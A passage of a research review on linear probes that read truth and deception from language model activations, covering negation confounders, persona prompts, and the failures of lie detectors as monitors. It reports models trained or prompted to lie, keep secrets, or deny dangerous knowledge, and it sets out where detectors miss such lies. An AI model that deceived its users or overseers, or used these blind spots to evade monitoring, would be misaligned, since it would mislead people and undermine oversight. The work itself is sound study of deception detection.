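The probe still works, though weakly, when t_G is longer than t_P. It detects nothing when the two are equally long, and its answers reverse when t_P is longer. Marks and Tegmark saw a similar progression through the layers of LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the direction from false to true for statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions were at right angles in later layers and finally aligned. By the formula, t_P is longer than t_G at first and shorter later.

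Bürger and colleagues used a two-by-two grid, with equal numbers of statements from each dataset, and regressed the activations on τ and τ·p by ordinary least squares. Chemists would recognise this as classical calibration with a designed set of mixtures, like the grid of fructose and sucrose.

Their method gives patterns, but they used t_G as a filter by projecting new activations onto it. If t_G and t_P overlap, this projection gives ‖t_G‖² + t_Gᵀt_P for a true affirmative statement and ‖t_G‖² − t_Gᵀt_P for a true negated one. Projecting onto the part of t_G perpendicular to t_P would make the two values equal. That part is the net analyte signal of t_G in this two-concept model.

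### Six topics and 208 replies

Bürger and colleagues used statements on six topics: the locations of cities, Spanish translations, chemical symbols, classes of animals, the home countries of inventors, and scientific facts. Each topic had between 164 and 1,496 statements, and every statement also had a negated version. The main model was the chat version of LLaMA3-8B, in which true and false statements separated best at layer 12. They found the same structure in that model's base version, in LLaMA2-13B and in Gemma-7B, and later added Mistral-7B. All of these models date from 2023 or 2024.

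On a topic left out of training, t_G classified both affirmative and negated statements with high accuracy. t_P classified affirmative statements well but got almost every negated one wrong, as the model predicts.

To test whether two directions were enough, Bürger and colleagues reduced each dataset to the mean of its true statements and the mean of its false ones, then computed the principal components of these means. With only affirmative statements, the first component explained about 60 per cent of the variance. When negated statements were included, the first two components together explained just over 60 per cent, and their cosines with t_G and t_P were 0.87 and 0.93, respectively. Adding statements joined by "and" or "or" produced no important third component.

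This still leaves more than a third of the truth-related variance unexplained, and some of it seems to be specific to each topic. After Bürger and colleagues projected both directions out of the city activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. With six equally weighted topics, the fitted t_G would contain a sixth of each topic's own direction, and with more topics it would contain less of each.

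Their lie detector, called TTPD, combines t_G with a separate direction for polarity. It multiplies the projection onto t_G by the square root of the number of tokens, because the projection shrinks in longer statements. They compared it with logistic regression and with contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no truth labels and searches for a direction that assigns opposite truth values to a statement and its negation. They trained all three methods on balanced affirmative and negated statements. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

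| Test | TTPD | Logistic regression | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen topics, affirmative and negated | 93.9 | 94.5 | 82.3 |
| Statements with "and" or "or" | 75.1 | 70.2 | 69.7 |
| Clear lies and clear truthful replies | 95 | 79 | 73 |

Logistic regression did as well as TTPD on unseen topics, so the balanced data evidently mattered more there than explicitly modeling two directions. TTPD did better on texts unlike the training data.

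The lies came from 26 role-play scenarios, each with one version that gave the model a reason to lie and one that did not. In one scenario, an estate agent is selling a house with hidden termites. LLaMA3-8B produced 208 replies, which Bürger sorted by hand. The 95 per cent figure covers only the 49 clear lies and 55 clear truthful replies, and the other half of the replies were ambiguous or fit neither category. TTPD recognised 68 per cent of the ambiguous lies. Conference slides by Bürger and colleagues give a final figure of 93.8 per cent for the 52 scenario versions.

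TTPD might have detected the motive to lie rather than the lie itself. The model gave only six honest replies when it had a motive to lie, and TTPD classified about 90 per cent of these correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. This result is encouraging, but six replies are too few to rule out that TTPD detected the motive.

Coding τ as +1 or −1 is also a simplification, since it leaves no value for statements that are neither true nor false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) identifies three flawed assumptions in existing truth probes and proposes a probe with more than two classes.

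### How many combinations a design needs

Negation is only one possible confounder. Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA-2-13B, true statements separated from false ones in opposite directions for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", although neither form contains "not". The confounder here could be whether the first number is larger, and a dataset needs both kinds of comparison to separate that from truth.

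Separating truth from one confounder takes four kinds of statement. With k confounders that can each be present or absent, there are 2^(k+1) combinations. A researcher can use fewer by making stronger assumptions, which is a standard result in the design of experiments. The table gives the sizes of the smallest balanced designs.

| Confounders | All combinations | If each concept adds its own pattern | If pairs of concepts may also have joint effects |
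|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 2,048 | 12 | 24 |
| k | 2^(k+1) | Smallest multiple of 4 above k + 1 | Smallest multiple of 8 that is at least 2(k + 1) |

The design in the third column, with two confounders and four combinations, is risky because the code for truth always equals the product of the codes for the confounders. Any joint effect of the two confounders would therefore be included in the estimate of t_G. Such effects are plausible, since t_P is itself a joint effect of truth and polarity. The design in the fourth column keeps joint effects of any two concepts out of the estimate of t_G, but not joint effects of three or more.

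Natural text seldom provides these combinations in useful proportions. If a share n of the statements is negated, and half of each kind are true, then half the difference between the means of true and false statements is

t_G + (1 − 2n)·t_P.

Levinstein and Herrmann's enlarged training set had 550 negations and roughly 16,000 affirmative statements, so negations made up about 3 per cent of it. By this formula, the negations removed only 7 per cent of t_P. The formula is only a rough guide here because the probes were neural networks, but it may explain why the extra data helped so little.

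Regressing the activations on τ and τ·p together would correct for the imbalance. But when only 3 per cent of statements are negated, the two labels correlate at 0.93, and estimating t_G as precisely as with a balanced design would take about eight times as many statements. With more confounders, unusual combinations become even rarer. If two confounders independently take their unusual values in 3 per cent of texts each, both do so in about one text in 1,100. Some combinations may never occur, because people rarely write statements such as "Paris is not in Japan". No method can make up for a missing combination without an assumption about what its activations would have been.

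In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained truth probes on more than 40 datasets and found that the diversity of the data helped the probes generalise more than its volume did.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows the effect of leaving a combination out of the data. It uses a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same label, so a probe fitted to those trials could be detecting either. Trials with rivals reverse the link between the true bit and the prescribed answer, just as "not" reverses the link between association and truth.

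Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it answered every rival falsely. At the last layer, a truth probe fitted to ally trials scored an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials. A probe fitted to both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit was still present in them, and the low score alone does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth. Better separation of the labels may not explain the whole gain, because the second probe also had about twice as many examples. The second probe may also simply detect a copy of the bit from the prompt.

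A probe fitted to ally trials does not always reverse on rival trials. In two versions of Llama-3.1-8B with different training settings, such probes scored 0.056 and 0.815 on rival trials. The two versions also behaved differently, because the second gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit. Jayabahu could not have predicted which result to expect from the ally trials alone.

### When earlier sentences move the reading

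Bürger and colleagues fitted t_G to single statements without preceding text. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) studied how a truth probe's output changes when other sentences come before the statement. They placed a premise before a hypothesis, such as a statement that New York is in the northern hemisphere before an answer about when its days are shortest. They then negated the premise, replaced it with an unrelated one, scrambled its characters or left it out. They tested two sizes of Llama 2 and two versions of OLMo-7B.

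These results are for Llama 2 7B on school science questions, at the layer where each probe was most accurate. The difference-in-means probe is the simple form of Marks and Tegmark's mass-mean probe. The last two columns compare the average size of the shift, in either direction, with the shift that the original premise caused.

| Probe | Training texts | Supporting premise | No premise | Contradicting premise | Shift from scrambled premise | Shift from unrelated premise |
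|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Without premises | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Logistic regression | With premises | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Difference in means | Without premises | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Difference in means | With premises | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.61 |

A relevant premise can reasonably move the reading, since people also judge a claim by what they have just learned. The last two columns show a problem. For logistic regression trained without premises, a string of random characters moved the reading about as much as the relevant premise did. Training with premises roughly halved this effect.

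Schouten and colleagues also shifted the premise's activations in Llama 2 13B along the truth direction, from true towards false. This lowered the readings for hypotheses that followed from the premise by up to about ten percentage points. The model therefore appears to use the direction when it relates one sentence to another, so some dependence on context is part of how the direction works.

The position of a false statement also affects how well truth probes transfer. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that probes transferred well between short conversations that end on a lie, but poorly to other formats.

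### A direction that reverses during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a larger effect in Gemma 3 27B. They asked yes-or-no questions, supplied both possible answers, and fitted a logistic regression to the activations at the word "Yes" or "No" to predict whether the answer was factual. This probe worked on new questions asked without any context. Its predictions reversed after a prompt that declared that today was "opposite day" and gave a few examples of wrong answers.

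They suspected that the probe had learned which answer was expected of the model, so they added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data. This is the same remedy as adding negated statements. The new probe gave consistent readings with and without the opposite-day prompt.

The readings still reversed in other conversations. Lampinen and colleagues replayed one conversation in which a model discusses its own consciousness and another in which a model praises the power of chakras and finally calls itself a god. Readings for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but readings for questions about the conversation's topic reversed. The model's answers changed in a similar way. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly.

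| Questions | No context | After the opposite-day prompt | After the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 (either conversation) |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 |
| Chakras | 77.8 | Not reported | 0 |

The correct answers about a model's consciousness are open to dispute, which makes the chakra questions better evidence.

Several variations suggest that the readings depend on the role the model is playing. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Two science fiction stories, one about a civilisation inside the sun and one about a language model that becomes conscious, had much less effect. Adding an exchange to the chakra conversation in which the model criticised its earlier replies moved the readings part of the way back. The 12-billion-parameter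 Gemma 3 behaved much like the larger model, but readings from the 4-billion-parameter version changed little.

The effect of steering could reverse as well. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a different direction to the token before the answer. Adding it pushed the model towards "yes" when there was no context, but towards "no" on chakra questions after the chakra conversation. On the consciousness questions, its effect was similar with and without the conversation. They tested only a few conversations, so it is unclear how common such reversals are.

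Refitting a probe in each condition can make a representation appear to change. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B different instructions. In one case, a refitted probe scored 0.080 on rival trials, while a probe fitted in another condition and then frozen scored 0.986 on the same trials. Refitting cannot explain the drift in Gemma, because Lampinen and colleagues kept their probe fixed throughout each conversation.

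In the notation of Bürger and colleagues, a conversation could add a term, τ·c·t_C, where c is +1 when the model's role fits the facts and −1 when it contradicts them. If t_C is longer than t_G, the reading reverses when c is −1, as it does with negation. On this view, t_G is an average over the contexts in the training data, so it is only as general as those contexts are varied. The added term also depends on the topic, since general questions kept their readings in the chakra conversation, so adding those questions to the training data would be unlikely to help. The data would need questions about chakras from both inside and outside the conversation.

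Alternatively, the probe may always have tracked what the current speaker would assert, which agreed with the facts almost everywhere in its training data. The argument between two copies of a model fits this explanation well. Bürger returned to the problem with von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which calls for training data that separate truth from confounders such as role-play and compliance with instructions.

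Jayabahu's approach could be used to test whether the activations still contain the factual answer after such a conversation. A researcher would fit one probe to chakra questions from before and after the conversation, using factual labels for both, and test it on new chakra questions in both settings. If the probe succeeded in both, the activations would still contain the factual answer, and the reversal would be a failure of the original direction to track it.

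## Lie detection when a model plays a character

If a truth probe tracks whatever the current speaker would assert, it may not detect lies reliably, because anyone can ask a language model to play a speaker who is wrong. By 2025, several groups were training probes on deception instead of on the truth of single statements. This required examples of a model deceiving, which were easiest to get by telling the model to deceive.

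### Probes trained on instructions

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built one of the best-known such probes in 2025. They placed the same simple facts after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest, then trained a logistic regression to tell the two sets of activations apart. To judge a new reply, they averaged the probe's output over the reply's tokens and compared the average with a threshold. They aimed to set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1 per cent of ordinary replies. They reported that it caught at least 96 per cent of the lies in a role-playing test.

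Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the experiment in *Did you lie?* and found that the released code took the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of the intended averages for whole replies. With the intended threshold, the detection rate fell to 73.2 per cent. The drop means that the intended threshold is higher, so the original one must have flagged more than 1 per cent of ordinary replies.

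Later in 2025, Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues published Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that open-weight models told for different reasons, such as to keep a secret or to avoid helping with a weapon. In many of its settings, probes of this kind did little better than guessing. Some of the benchmark's labels are doubtful. One part counts a wrong answer to a question about dangerous knowledge as a lie if the model answers the same question correctly in harmless contexts. When Cooney and colleagues had a second model check Llama 3.3 70B's answers, the second model's verdicts differed from 34 per cent of the labels on lies and 13 per cent of the labels on honest replies.

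A more basic problem with the training data is that every dishonest example follows an instruction to be dishonest, so a probe may detect only the instruction. Jayabahu tested this by inserting replies that gave no answer after instructions to be honest or dishonest. None of these replies could be a lie, yet probes could still distinguish which instruction preceded them.

### Fifteen characters who are wrong about the world

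Von Klinski and colleagues wanted a model to state falsehoods without being directly asked to. They wrote system prompts, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, for 15 personas. Five exist in real life, such as a flat-earther, five come from fiction, such as a Party member from Orwell's *1984*, and five from history, such as a medieval physician. The prompts describe only the persona ("You are a staunch flat-earther") and don't tell the model what to answer.

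Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered yes-or-no questions in one short sentence, once in character and once as the ordinary assistant. A question stayed in the dataset only if all three models gave the correct answer as the assistant and clearly contradicted it in character. That left 1,486 questions and 8,916 responses, two per model for each question.

In these data, every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true answer follows the assistant's prompt, so a probe could predict the label from the prompt alone. The researchers therefore added a control in which both answers follow the persona prompt. The same flat-earther calls the Earth flat in one copy and round in the other, so a probe can succeed only by responding to the answer.

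They tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions, and their own new probe. The table gives each probe's AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B, averaged over the personas. A probe with an AUROC below 0.5 tends to rank false answers above true ones.

| Probe | Training examples | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements | True and false statements, some negated | 0.628 | 0.607 |
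| Statements in chat | The same statements as replies to a request for a fact | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| Instructed honesty, regression | Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Instructed honesty, principal components | Nearly the same data | 0.921 | 0.824 |
| Role-play scenarios | Characters with a reason to lie or to be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 |
| "Did you lie?" | The model's answer to this question after an honest or false reply | 0.901 | 0.328 |
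| DolusChat | Replies that repeat or contradict facts in the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | One pair of answers, yes and no | 0.549 | 0.325 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | One pair of answers, yes and no | 0.196 | 0.655 |
| New probe | Statements in chat, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 |

Among the earlier probes that did well in the first column, the one trained on DolusChat and the one trained on statements in chat kept their scores in the second. In both training sets, the true and false replies follow the same prompt. The others were trained on examples whose prompts differed between honest and dishonest replies. On Gemma 4, however, the probe trained on statements in chat scored only 0.672 in the first column and 0.215 in the second.

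One possible objection is that the control inserts an answer the model would not have given, because a flat-earther persona would not have called the Earth round. The researchers checked this by placing both answers after the assistant's prompt, where the false answer is the one the model would not have given. The "Did you lie?" probe's score rose from 0.328 to 0.991, and the score of the regression on instructed honesty rose from 0.438 to 0.819. Inserted text alone does not explain the failures, so something about the persona prompt must explain them.

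### Truth against likelihood, belief and obedience

After a persona prompt, the true answer is also the less likely one, contradicts the persona's beliefs, and disobeys the instruction to stay in character. Von Klinski and colleagues built a dataset for each of these confounders, in which the truth always conflicts with that confounder.

The test for likelihood was a quiz in which the user supplies the facts but awards a point for each wrong answer. After 16 rounds, most of them answered wrongly, the model assigned a higher probability to the false reply than to the honest one in all 100 pairs. Normally the honest reply is more likely, as it was in 83 per cent of pairs in the persona data, when each answer followed its own prompt.

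For belief, the prompt introduces a character such as Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and says the reply may agree or disagree with her. This separates holding a belief from being told to express it. For compliance, the prompt requires an answer in square brackets. When asked for 7 + 6, the model answers either "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, or "[11]", which is incorrect but follows it.

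| Probe (Llama 3.3 70B) | Likelihood | Persona's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Statements in chat | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructed honesty, regression | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Instructed honesty, principal components | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-play scenarios | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
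| DolusChat | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All but one of the earlier probes scored 0.5 or lower on compliance. The "Are you being deceptive?" probe scored 0.956, but this is hardly a success because it ranked every pair backwards on the belief test.

The new probe is a logistic regression on the token that ends the model's turn. A third of its training examples are affirmative statements about cities, Spanish words or chemical symbols, and another third are negated ones. The rest are yes-or-no questions with an instruction that calls for the wrong answer, such as "always answer with No" before a question whose answer is yes. The data include both answers, and the factually correct one counts as honest even though it disobeys the instruction. All three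 models gave the obedient wrong answer a probability of over 99 per cent, so the correct answer in these examples is also the unlikely one.

Truth and obedience thus agree in two thirds of the training examples and conflict in one third, so their correlation is about 1/3. A difference in means would still contain a third of the obedience pattern. A regression can remove it because obedience now varies among both the true and the false answers. Removing the planted artefacts required the same kind of variation.

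The perfect scores on the three tests are unsurprising, since the researchers chose the training data with these confounders in mind. The persona result is stronger evidence, because no persona appeared in training. Adding the questions with orders to answer wrongly raised the score under a shared persona prompt from 0.885 to 0.976 on Llama, and leaving out the chemical symbols did not change the gain. In the same condition, the new probe scored 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4. It scored lowest on fictional characters, with a minimum of 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books on Gemma 3.

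It is less clear how far the three confounders explain the older probes' failures. If they were the main cause, probes that did badly on these tests should also do badly under a shared persona prompt. But across the nine earlier versions on Llama, the rank correlation between test score and persona score is close to zero for each test (between about −0.2 and 0.1). Among them, DolusChat has the worst compliance score and the best persona score. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three tests but only 0.171 under the shared persona prompt. The researchers conclude from this that other confounders remain. Putting an answer in the wrong brackets may also have little in common with stepping out of character.

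### One fitted probe with two names

Jayabahu calls the underlying problem perfect aliasing. In the game with allies and rivals, a truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe fitted to ally trials have identical labels, so they are the same probe with the same weights. On rival trials, one label is the reverse of the other, so the two scores must add up to 1:

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for truth.

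The Gemma-2-9B probe that scored 0.006 for truth therefore scores 0.994 for the prescribed answer, which makes it a nearly perfect detector of that answer. Scores convert the same way in the persona data, where an answer agrees with the persona exactly when it is false. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.328 for truth on Llama and 0.171 on Gemma 4, so it scores 0.672 and 0.829 for agreement with the persona. A score far below 0.5 is evidence that a probe tracks something negatively correlated with truth in the test data.

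The gap between refitted and frozen probes in Llama-3.1-8B came from a larger experiment with 15 instructions about how to treat rivals. Under 14 of these instructions, probes refitted to the ally trials scored from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials. One direction, fitted under the remaining instruction and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. Among pairs of instructions that made the model lie at similar rates, the refitted scores differed by a median of 0.335 and the frozen ones by 0.025.

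Refitting a direction can work better than freezing it. In a harder version of the game, the model has to work out the bit, for example from the lengths of two queues and a rule for comparing them. On this version, directions frozen on the simple version scored as low as 0.282, while refitted directions reached 1.000.

The harder version also helps with the worry that the probe reads a copy of the bit from the prompt. When the prompt states the bit, a probe fitted to both allies and rivals can read it by layer 4 of Gemma-2-9B. When the model has to infer the bit, the probe is at chance through layer 16 and reaches 1.000 by layer 24, so it must be reading something the model computed. But none of the models tested lied reliably in this version, so it is unknown whether the result would hold for one that did.

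Jayabahu's recommendations follow from these results:

1. Fit truth probes to both truthful and deceptive contexts when labelled examples of both exist.
2. Score one frozen direction across all conditions and report it beside the refitted probes.
3. Change the symbols that stand for each answer from trial to trial, so that a probe cannot succeed by predicting the next token.
4. Report how often the model lies separately for each true answer. A model that always tells rivals "0" lies about half the time without responding to the truth at all.
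5. Choose token positions that mean the same thing in each model's chat format, and report the uncertainty of every score.

The first recommendation matters most for a model that has not yet been caught lying, but it is hard to follow there because nobody has labelled lies from that model.

### Larger models and trained liars

Most of the evidence so far comes from models with 70 billion parameters or fewer, lying because a prompt told them to. Cooney and colleagues tested both limits. They compared four detectors:

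- the Goldowsky-Dill probe on instructed honesty;
- their own "Did you lie?" probe;
- a classifier that uses the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions;
- a second language model that reads the first one's written reasoning and judges whether it lied.

For prompted lies, 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters answered trivia questions after one of 64 prompts that encourage honesty or 64 that encourage lying. All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations from 0.41 to 0.71. This is encouraging, but the type of prompt again predicts the label. More capable models may represent their instructions more clearly, in which case a probe that detects only the instruction would also do better on them.

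To study trained lies, the researchers fine-tuned two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to keep various secrets, producing 13 models. One was trained to believe that the user is a woman and to deny it when asked. To check that the model holds this belief and is not just reciting a denial, they kept only training transcripts whose reasoning stated it, then set new tasks where the belief matters but doesn't come up directly. One such task was translating "I was very pleased" into French, where the adjective depends on the speaker's gender. Models based on the older Qwen used the gender they had learned in 60 per cent of such cases, and those based on the newer one did so in 78 per cent.

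The table gives median scores on the Qwen models. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on lies and on honest replies, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed honesty | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

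The first two detectors rank trained lies equally well, so the instructed-honesty probe is less accurate because of its threshold, which was set using ordinary replies. The judge that reads the reasoning reached 0.82, but the researchers had selected transcripts whose reasoning revealed the secret.

They also gave the gender secret to a Qwen model through its prompt, without fine-tuning it. The "Did you lie?" probe then reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85, while the instructed-honesty probe stayed at 0.50. So fine-tuning seems to have caused the decline in the "Did you lie?" probe, but the instructed-honesty probe could not detect this kind of lie with or without fine-tuning.

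Cooney and colleagues consider it plausible that such detectors can help as one auditing tool among many, since a moderate signal is enough when auditors combine it with other techniques. They think detectors that support confident claims about what a model believes are far out of reach.

### More kinds of lie and more flexible probes

A linear probe may be too simple to detect lies. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared several kinds of probe on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. They trained the probes on 1,000 examples from DolusChat and tested them on four parts of Liars' Bench, using activations from a fifth and two thirds of the way through the layers. One probe added products of pairs of activation values to the usual weighted sum. The last column gives results for a probe trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half. Unlike the others, it also reads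 the activations after a follow-up question about deception.

| What the model lies about | Linear probe, early layer | Linear probe, later layer | Probe with products, later layer | Trained on the same kind of lie, later layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, to win a game | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a dangerous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
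| Having dangerous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

The more flexible probe did not help overall, and neither did replacing the activations with sparse autoencoder features, which Moustafa and colleagues tried on Gemma-2-27B. The last column suggests that the activations usually contain enough information to separate honest from dishonest replies, but that information may not be about lying, since the replies within one test set may also differ in other ways.

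DolusChat also divides lies into fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. No type was consistently the best to train on, and training on all three together never gave the best result.

The lowest scores come from models that deny having dangerous knowledge. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the models represent these lies in the opposite way to plain fabrications. Jayabahu's argument allows a simpler explanation, that the probe learned some other concept that happens to vary inversely with lying in this test. For example, denying dangerous knowledge is a lie, but it is also the cautious response that safety training encourages.

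### Where the studies conflict

All four studies find that a probe can work very well on one set of lies and fail on another, and the two that tried more flexible classifiers gained little from them. The studies seem to disagree about whether more varied training data help. Mixing types of lie did not help Moustafa and colleagues. When Cooney and colleagues trained the instructed-honesty probe on more varied instructions, its median accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. But one extra kind of example made a large difference for von Klinski and colleagues, probably because it separated truth from obedience. Adding more kinds of lie does not do this if honesty and obedience still go together in each kind.

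The "Did you lie?" probe was the best activation-based detector of trained lies but among the worst with personas. A model playing a character may answer the follow-up question as the character. A flat-earther who called the Earth round would have to admit to lying, even though the statement is true, which would reverse the probe's reading. The trained models were not playing characters. If this explanation is right, removing the persona prompt before asking the question should restore the probe's accuracy.

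DolusChat probes were the most stable of the older probes with personas, but they fell to 0.13 on denials of dangerous knowledge. The two groups used different models, amounts of data and token positions, so the comparison is loose. Still, using the same prompt for true and false replies removes only one confounder. Nobody has yet reported how the new probe performs on models trained to lie, or on conversations in which a model drifts into a character over many turns.

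### What counts as a lie

Every score in these studies depends on labels, and to label a statement a lie, researchers must compare it with what the model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers often cannot establish what a model believes. They focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. An actor speaking false lines is not deceiving in this sense, because the actor expects the audience to know the lines are false.

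Their experiments suggest that models treat some prompts as fiction and others as fact. In one scenario from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model plays a guard at a secure facility under the White House, and the president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its own posture and voice. When the researchers asked Gemini who would write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. It nearly always dropped roles like the guard when they told it to stop role-playing.

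When a prompt stated that Gemini was Qwen, a different company's model, Gemini usually kept claiming to be Qwen even after the same request to stop. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have this effect, so simple obedience is a poor explanation. Smith and colleagues conclude that the prompt had changed what the model believed about itself, in which case the claim was false but not a lie.

They also consider replacing deception with a simpler target, statements that the model knows to be false. Labeling these statements doesn't require knowing the model's motive, but it still requires knowing what the model believes. It is also unclear how to label fiction. One could count everything a character says as false, even when it is true, or count none of it as false.

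Levinstein and Herrmann had raised a related objection in 2023. They argued that a probe trained on statements with agreed labels might detect what most people believe, what appears in textbooks or what some particular person believes, since these nearly always coincide with truth in such data. They also argued that a probe has found a belief only if the model uses the information the probe detects. For example, someone whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market can make good forecasts by reversing the uncle's advice, but those forecasts are not the uncle's beliefs, because he does not act on them.

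Jayabahu's direction has not met that standard. It read the true bit perfectly in the reward-trained Gemma-2-9B, but adding it to the activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the strengths tested.

Researchers have responded either with definitions of lying that don't require settling what a model really believes, or with stricter checks on belief. Von Klinski and colleagues call a statement a lie if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant consistently says when it has no reason to lie, even if the model is playing someone who would disagree. They chose this definition because the user reads the same falsehood whatever produced it. Cooney and colleagues count a statement as a lie only if the model believes the opposite in the same context. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), which uses transcripts from Liars' Bench, counts a reply as a lie if the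 model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly.

None of these covers misleading statements that are true. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models can reliably deceive in this way. The definitions give different verdicts on simple cases:

| Definition | A flat-earther persona says the Earth is flat | A model with orders to deceive gives a wrong answer | A true statement meant to mislead |
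|---|---|---|---|
| Von Klinski and colleagues | Lie | Lie | Not a lie |
| Cooney and colleagues | Lie only if the model still believes the Earth is round | Lie only if it still believes the right answer | Not a lie |
| *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* | Not a lie, without orders to deceive | Lie, if it otherwise answers correctly | Not a lie |
| Strategic deception (Smith and colleagues) | Only if the model aims to convince someone | Only if the model aims to convince someone | Deception |

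The choice of definition determines what a monitor flags. Under the first definition, a perfect detector would flag the model whenever a novelist asked it for a flat-earther's dialogue. Under the second, it would not flag a model that had accepted a dangerous falsehood from its prompt as true.

The assistant's usual answer is the easiest of these references to measure, but we can't tell from the persona dataset whether a probe detects it. The dataset includes only questions that the assistant answers correctly, so its belief and the facts always give the same label, which is another case of perfect aliasing. Questions that the assistant consistently gets wrong would separate the two. If it always repeats a common misconception, a probe for its beliefs should rate the misconception as honest, while a probe for the facts should not.

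## Harmful requests and the style in which they are written

Harm is easier to label than lying, because people can usually judge whether a request is harmful without knowing what the model believes. But models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a probe trained to detect harm may instead detect that the model is about to refuse. Harmful requests in research datasets are also often phrased differently from harmless ones, so the probe may detect the phrasing.

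### Recognising harm and refusing to help

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, sorted requests into four groups by whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it. Usually, the model refuses harmful requests and accepts harmless ones. To tell harmfulness and refusal apart, the researchers located these two usual groups in activation space and checked which one the exceptions (accepted harmful requests and refused harmless ones) were closer to.

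The activations grouped by harm at one token and by refusal at another. In a chat model's input, a few formatting tokens follow the user's request. At the last token of the request itself, harmful requests that the model accepted were closer to the refused harmful ones, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to the accepted harmless ones. At the last formatting token, the activations grouped by whether the model was about to refuse, so the accepted harmful requests were closer to the accepted harmless ones, and the refused harmless requests were closer to the refused harmful ones. Zhao and colleagues also checked neighbouring tokens, and only the last token of the request tracked harm correctly for both accepted harmful and refused harmless requests in every model.

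The difference between the harmful and harmless groups at the first position gives a harm direction, and a similar difference at the second gives a refusal direction. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found a cosine of only about 0.1 between them. By itself, this is weak evidence that the two are distinct, because the directions come from different tokens and what counts as a low cosine depends on the token. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) measured the activations of four models just before they reply and found only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions. In one of the models, OLMo-3, a cosine at that token would have to exceed 0.41 to stand out from chance.

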